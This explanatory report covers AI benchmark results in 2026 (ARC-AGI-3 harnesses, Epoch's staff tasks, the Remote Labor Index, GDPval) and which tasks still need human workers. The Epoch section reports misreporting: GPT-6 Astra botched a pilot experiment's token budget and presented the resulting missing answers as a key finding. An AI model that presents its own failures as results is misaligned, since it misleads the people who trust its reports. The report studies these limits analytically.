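OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, although it could still see its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, at about one character each, so the context had room for roughly 42 pictures, too few for a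 level that takes 50 actions.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarizes a conversation when it gets too long, instead of deleting old moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text. With Schema, the same model scored 95.35% on the same games.

The last of these numbers is less comparable. When a game scored below 80, Schema reran it with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Schema also gave the model more specific help by having it identify objects and write down rules. Such help may not carry over to other games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on one game but left it at zero on another.

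Chollet distinguished fair from unfair help in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. The article's headline comparison is doubtful because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is for the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% appears to be for the hidden ones.

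### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses on its 55 semi-private games, which it keeps hidden but uses to test commercial models. The *Standard* harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The *Provider Adapter* harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning setting. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

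| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

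The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each harness and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That baseline is the median for players who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

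### What the gap suggests about memory

Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so the 37-point gap between its best scores can't come from a difference in what it knew beforehand. At every effort setting, it could work out nearly all the games if the harness preserved enough of what it had already done.

In the Standard harness, more reasoning made up for some of the lost memory. The score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, while the cost fell by almost a third. Effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter, because the model could remember its conclusions and reuse them instead of reconstructing the game on every move. On the runs that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter cut total tokens by 49%.

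The Provider Adapter also raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% at the no-reasoning setting, which is harder to explain. If that setting switches off the private reasoning, the adapter had almost none to preserve, and most of the gain would have to come from a better record of the game. ARC Prize did not test preserved reasoning and compaction separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The Standard harness may also be a distribution shift for the model. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so a harness that deletes this reasoning puts the model in a situation that was rare or absent in training. Part of the gap may therefore come from unfamiliar conditions, and a model trained differently might lose less.

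### The notes Astra wrote

Astra recorded what it saw in shorthand. In the game s5i5, the player changes the length and direction of colored mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra's notes on level 8 included "hub q2", for the current rotation, and "14=1", for the length of the color-14 mechanism. They also included the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which means lengthening the color-8 mechanism to three, then retracting the color-10 mechanism to two, then shortening the color-8 mechanism to one.

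Sixteen frames later, the notes listed where to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)" and "14+=(59,11)". The game does not label its controls, so Astra had learned what they did by playing. With the list, it could act on a plan without first testing the controls.

In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then others for combat and for predicting the patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened, which helps guard against false rules in the notes. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

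### What the games cost

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each tester therefore cost at most about $18 a game, roughly one-nineteenth of Astra's cost. Many testers failed, so paying one person does not guarantee a solution, but paying ten people, the number who tried each game during its design, would have cost at most about $178 a game.

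ARC Prize also compares the price of using Astra with the cost of the energy a human brain uses, about 0.067 cents a game at household electricity prices. This exaggerates the difference, because Astra's price covers computers, staff and profit as well as electricity. In September 2026, Astra was more efficient than people in actions but not in money.

### The model or the harness?

Constantin (2026) states the skeptical reading in the title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The test's original rules give this reading some support. ARC Prize first planned to report official scores without any special harness, because a generally intelligent system would not need outside help with each new task. It still believes that such a system should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Failing to write down what it will need later is a real weakness in a model that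 can take notes, and the 62.7% figure measures that weakness.

The other reading is that the Standard harness imposed a handicap that no human player had, since people remember why they made their last move. Unlike a harness in which engineers have written down a way to approach the problem, the Provider Adapter contains no rules, strategies or hints about the games, so Astra must have worked out the rules and strategies itself.

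The second reading is stronger on whether a system can learn an unfamiliar environment. The 99.9% measures the model and its memory together, but a person's score also depends on memory. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize now reports both results.

Neither score shows how much Astra practiced on similar games in training. Hidden games prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but developers could still generate similar games for it to practice on.

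The games are also much simpler than most places where people work. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each level has a fixed goal. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and the player can undo a move or restart a level. A robot in a kitchen has to act while other things are moving, and it can't undo breaking a glass. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence.

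### Later models and the next test

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported these newer scores in December.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini 4 Argon's scores differed between harnesses even more than OpenAI's did. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the Standard harness, where a model has to rely on its own notes. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor in that harness by less than eight points, so most of the difference between its scores in the two harnesses remained.

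Much smaller systems have also improved. ARC Prize's 2026 contest required entries to run offline on limited hardware. In June, Tufa Labs won the first interim prize with a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs told ARC Prize that the model did worse with hand-built tools and better when it improvised. By December, Tufa Labs had won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. That is higher than Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness, but Tufa Labs built its system for this test, and the contest uses a different set of hidden games.

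Alexis Fox and co-authors won the paper prize for a different approach to memory. Their system keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and the model searches it with code. The model doesn't have to decide in advance which details will matter, as it would when writing notes or a summary.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

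## Which tasks still reliably need a person?

People may keep doing a task for any of four reasons: machines can't do it, they do it too unreliably, they cost too much, or the law requires a person or customers want one. No robot can yet cook a range of simple meals from start to finish. An AI agent may write correct code on most attempts but still fail too often for anyone to use its code unchecked. Some businesses could automate a task but don't because a person is cheaper. People still buy tickets to watch humans play chess, although computers have been better than the world champion for decades.

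Poor transfer explains why machines can't do some tasks or do them unreliably, but people also keep jobs for other reasons. A machine that coped perfectly with new conditions would still be too expensive for some jobs and unwelcome in others. A task can also pass to machines because a price fell or a rule changed, even if the machines haven't improved. So people still doing a job is weak evidence about what machines can do.

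These reasons can also cause one another. Waymo's cars don't have permission to drive on California's freeways because the state banned them for repeatedly entering closed lanes. Poor transfer can also raise the price if every customer has to collect new training data.

### What economists expected

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Almost anyone can recognize a friend's face or crack an egg into a bowl, but few could write down how they do it. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used this idea to explain which work computers had taken over. Programmers had to spell out every step, so computers did bookkeeping and other tasks with explicit procedures. Tasks that depended on judgment, common sense or adaptability stayed with people. Clerical and factory jobs in the middle of the pay scale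 therefore shrank as a share of employment, while the shares of professionals and of cleaners and care workers grew.

Autor described two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough, or they can use machine learning to infer the rules from examples. He was cautious about machine learning and reported that some researchers expected it to be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions.

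Machine learning has since overcome the paradox in its original form, because models learned to read crumpled receipts and recognize voices without anyone writing down how. But models need examples instead, and there are often few records of a skill that people can't put into words, so robot companies pay for recordings of housework. Driverless cars' trouble with closed lanes suggests that the worry about exceptions was justified too.

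Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made a more specific forecast in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With the help of machine learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a classifier on nine features of those occupations and used it to estimate a probability for each of 702. They put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The nine features measured three bottlenecks:

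- **perception and manipulation**, such as finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces;
- **creative intelligence**, meaning originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- **social intelligence**, which covers persuasion, negotiation, noticing how others react, and caring for people.

Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on reasoning about flat layouts, against 95.8 for people, but was still behind at counting objects, with 82.7 against 94.0. Handling objects in unfamiliar places remains much harder for machines than describing them.

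Frey and Osborne's forecast did worst on creative work. It gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of being automatable, mathematicians about 5% and software developers about 4%. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Robots could still do only parts of cooking. One proof doesn't refute the estimates, because they apply to whole occupations and mathematicians still have jobs, but ranking cooks as more automatable than mathematicians now looks wrong.

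Their own account of creativity suggests why. They thought the main obstacle was stating clearly enough what makes a new idea good. That obstacle is small in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but it remains in graphic design, where clients may not know what a good result looks like until they see it.

The best evidence on social intelligence concerns persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion can no longer count as a skill that protects a job from machines. The study does not cover caring for people, which often takes physical help as well as the right words. A charity might also keep its human canvassers for a reason unrelated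 to ability, which is that donors dislike being persuaded by a machine.

### Testing models on one employer's work

Forecasts about occupations are hard to check because an occupation includes many tasks. Epoch AI, which reviewed the abilities of household robots, has also tested models on the work of its own staff.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how AI tools did in February 2026 on three tasks chosen by the researcher Anson Ho. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, but many of the website's predictions differed greatly from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still had so many small errors after some 40 comments that Ho preferred to start again. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of another article to a newsletter site but made up the footnotes.

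The footnotes were part of the task Ho found dullest, two hours of copying and formatting. Ho thought writing the article was easier than building the website, but expected AI to master the website first. Ho gave AI even odds of mastering the website by late 2027 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. Website code is easier to test than prose, and software companies will pay more for it.

By October, Epoch had a larger test of six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

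The requirements the models met may have been the easy ones, so they did not necessarily do two-thirds of the work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A reader who trusted the write-up would have believed a false result, and finding the mistake required checking how the experiment was set up.

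*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six recent models in November. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to improve a draft by checking it themselves.

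The "none on any task" result is partly due to how Epoch picks the tasks. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates charting in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do leaves only the ones they still fail. The result also reflects the standards of one small research group.

In the October round, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks where they had to infer a standard from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's charts, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic, while a staff designer made a simple one. Employers never write down much of what they want, so Polanyi's paradox still applies to the instructions even when the model can do each step.

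### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients on Upwork in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and audio. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client about $600, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

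The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now lists that score as 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

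Some of the rise may come from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft. But Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%, so better conditions alone probably don't explain the rise.

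Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. Current models need only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't do some tasks that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. An employer therefore can't use the time a task takes a person to judge whether it is safe to hand over.

Judging the results also still takes people. The Center for AI Safety and its partner Scale Labs built an automated judge and set its threshold so that its verdicts on four earlier models matched the human judges' average of 3.3%. It then rated two newer models far too highly.

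| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

This is a distribution shift in the grading, because the threshold suited the kinds of flaw that older models left, and newer models produce work that looks better than it is. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge could discover the poor quality only by opening the 3D file in the right program, and agents are still poor at operating such programs.

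Models score much higher on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment, and they take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the model's output with a professional's. In February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was about 4%.

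GDPval's tasks mostly call for text or office files, which models handle better than animation or 3D design. Everything the worker needs is in the brief or on the web, and nobody has to ask the client questions or adapt when the client changes their mind. About 5% of the tasks are set in the past, so a model asked to predict the energy market for early 2025 can look up what happened.

Whether a task still needs a person depends as much on the standard for the work as on the task itself. On another set of 91 office tasks, Claude Fable 5 had the best result but fully solved only 3%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable output, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that emerge only from combining several sources. GDPval compares a model with a real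 professional, who may overlook things too. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) reports a verdict between these extremes, that most of the AI's work was "minimally sufficient".

Even a perfect GDPval score would not mean that machines could do the 44 occupations it covers. Brand and Burnham expect that people would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

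### When an unreliable agent is worth using

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so these increases may overstate how much the agents improved.

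Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls the second kind of work complex inference coding.

A success rate below half can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, an agent succeeds with probability s, and checking its work takes k hours. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the failed tasks from scratch, the expected human time per task is

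k + (1 − s)h.

Delegating saves time when this is less than h, which means k < s × h. For a three-hour task, checking has to take less than 142 minutes at a success rate of 79%, 83 minutes at 46% and 45 minutes at 25%. An agent that fails three times out of four is therefore worth using only if its mistakes are easy to spot.

AI models make subtle mistakes often enough to matter. On October 6 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Its researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized AI agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

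The calculation treats a failure as lost time, but some failures can't be undone. While ChatGPT was mishandling Ho's footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers. An agent that can publish, pay or delete needs either a much lower failure rate or a person who approves the last step. Agents have improved at this sort of computer work since February. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the previous model. The new model still misses more than a quarter of the possible score, a large shortfall for someone who wants customer records updated without supervision.

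Whether a task still needs a person also depends on what the agent costs. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. A company can justify spending that much on people whose work is worth more, but not on every clerk. On the 91 office tasks, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5, so a business may have to choose between a cheap model that makes too many mistakes and a better one that costs more than the task is worth. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Their benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design and finance, where they expect the best models to matter most, and leaves out government and real estate.

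### Reading mammograms together

Some tasks go better when people and machines share them. In the Swedish breast screening program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomized trial of about 106,000 women compared this with having software first give each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

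*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut reading work by 44%. The saving could not have gone much above 50%, because a radiologist still looked at every image.

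The trial therefore supports the division of labor it tested, but it does not show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary, because nobody in it relied on the software alone. It also took place within one country's screening program, so a hospital with other scanners or patients would need to test the system again.

### Why people are poor emergency backups

An obvious way to share a task is to let the machine do everything and have a person step in when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often goes badly. Designers automate what they can, which leaves the hardest parts to the operator. The operator gets little practice because the machine handles the ordinary cases. The operator also has to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, and people can do that attentively for only about half an hour.

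People also miss things simply because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

If checking a machine's work follows the same pattern, a supervisor will miss a larger share of errors as the machine becomes more reliable. If a machine errs in 10% of cases and its supervisor misses 16% of those errors, 1.6% of cases end with an uncaught error. If the machine's error rate falls to 1% and the supervisor misses 30% of the errors, that figure falls to 0.3%. A tenfold reduction in the machine's errors would then reduce uncaught errors only about fivefold.

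The Swedish system partly avoids this problem. Fewer than one in 100 women at a screening has breast cancer, so radiologists are searching for something rare. The system uses the risk score to assign the second reader to a group in which cancer is much more common, and people search better when what they're looking for is more common. Each radiologist also keeps reading ordinary images, which keeps them in practice.

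People can get worse at a task when they lose practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may account for part of the drop.

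Taking over from the car also takes time. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels nearly 500 feet in the five seconds a distracted driver might need to look up, understand the scene and steer. Waymo's remote staff avoid this problem because they advise the car and never drive it.

### Changing the workplace instead of the machine

A business can change its conditions to suit existing machines instead of waiting for machines that can handle those conditions. Developers usually deal with distribution shift by trying to make a model trained on one distribution, P, work under another, Q, but a manager can often move Q closer to P.

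Suppose a robot picks boxed goods correctly 99% of the time and loose goods 70% of the time. In a warehouse where half the items are loose, it succeeds in 84.5% of picks, too few to be useful. If the owner persuades suppliers to box all but 5% of the items, the rate rises to 97.6%. If people pick the remaining loose items, the robot's rate rises to 99%. The robot's skill hasn't changed, so it would still succeed in only 84.5% of picks if it had to handle the original mix of items.

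Autor gave a real example of this approach from Amazon's warehouses, where people used to walk to the shelves. The company rearranged the buildings so that simple robots could carry whole shelves to the workers, who still picked out the items by hand. Frey and Osborne pointed to construction, where building sites are too irregular for most robots, but factories can make parts of a house in advance under controlled conditions. A dishwasher works in any kitchen because it only sprays water inside a closed box, while a person does the difficult work of clearing the table and arranging the plates.

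These examples suggest that redesign often splits a task and leaves people with the irregular part, which may then limit how much gets done. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. Ho argues that if a model wrote them, the hard part would become understanding the questions and following up on an answer during the conversation. A forecast that treats a job as a fixed list of tasks doesn't account for this shift, and will probably give too early a date for automating the whole job.

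### Ten tasks at the end of 2026

The table shows who could be relied on to do each task on the date given, which may differ from who usually does it. "Shared" means a machine does much of the work but a person still has to check it or do part of it.

| Task | Date | Who | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | September 2026 | Machine | As accurate as people | 98.1 against 98.0 for people, in tests by Rasheed and colleagues |
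| Asking for donations | June 2026 | Machine | More effective, though donors may prefer a person | Nearly three times as effective as canvassers (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
| Driving passengers on approved city streets | June 2026 | Machine | Reliable within set limits, with remote help | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, by Waymo's analysis |
| Reading mammograms | January 2026 | Shared | The trial did not test the software alone | 80.5% of cancers found with AI, 73.8% without (Gommers and colleagues) |
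| Making a basic chart | October 2026 | Shared | Acceptable most of the time, but not always | Partly automated at Epoch, according to Hong and colleagues |
| Monitoring AI training runs | October 2026 | Shared | Not reliable enough alone | 79% success without help, according to OpenAI |
| Writing code that serves AI models | October 2026 | Human | Not reliable enough | 25% success without help, also from OpenAI |
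| Freelance design, video and architecture | July 2026 | Human | Quality too low on most projects | 15.8% as good as a professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety |
| Identifying cell types in pathology images | September 2026 | Human | General-purpose systems lack the skill | Best score of 23.8 on microscopy and pathology, against 82.0 for people (Rasheed and colleagues) |
| Cooking simple meals | February 2026 | Human | Robots can do only parts of the task | No complete demonstration in Rivière and Denain's review |
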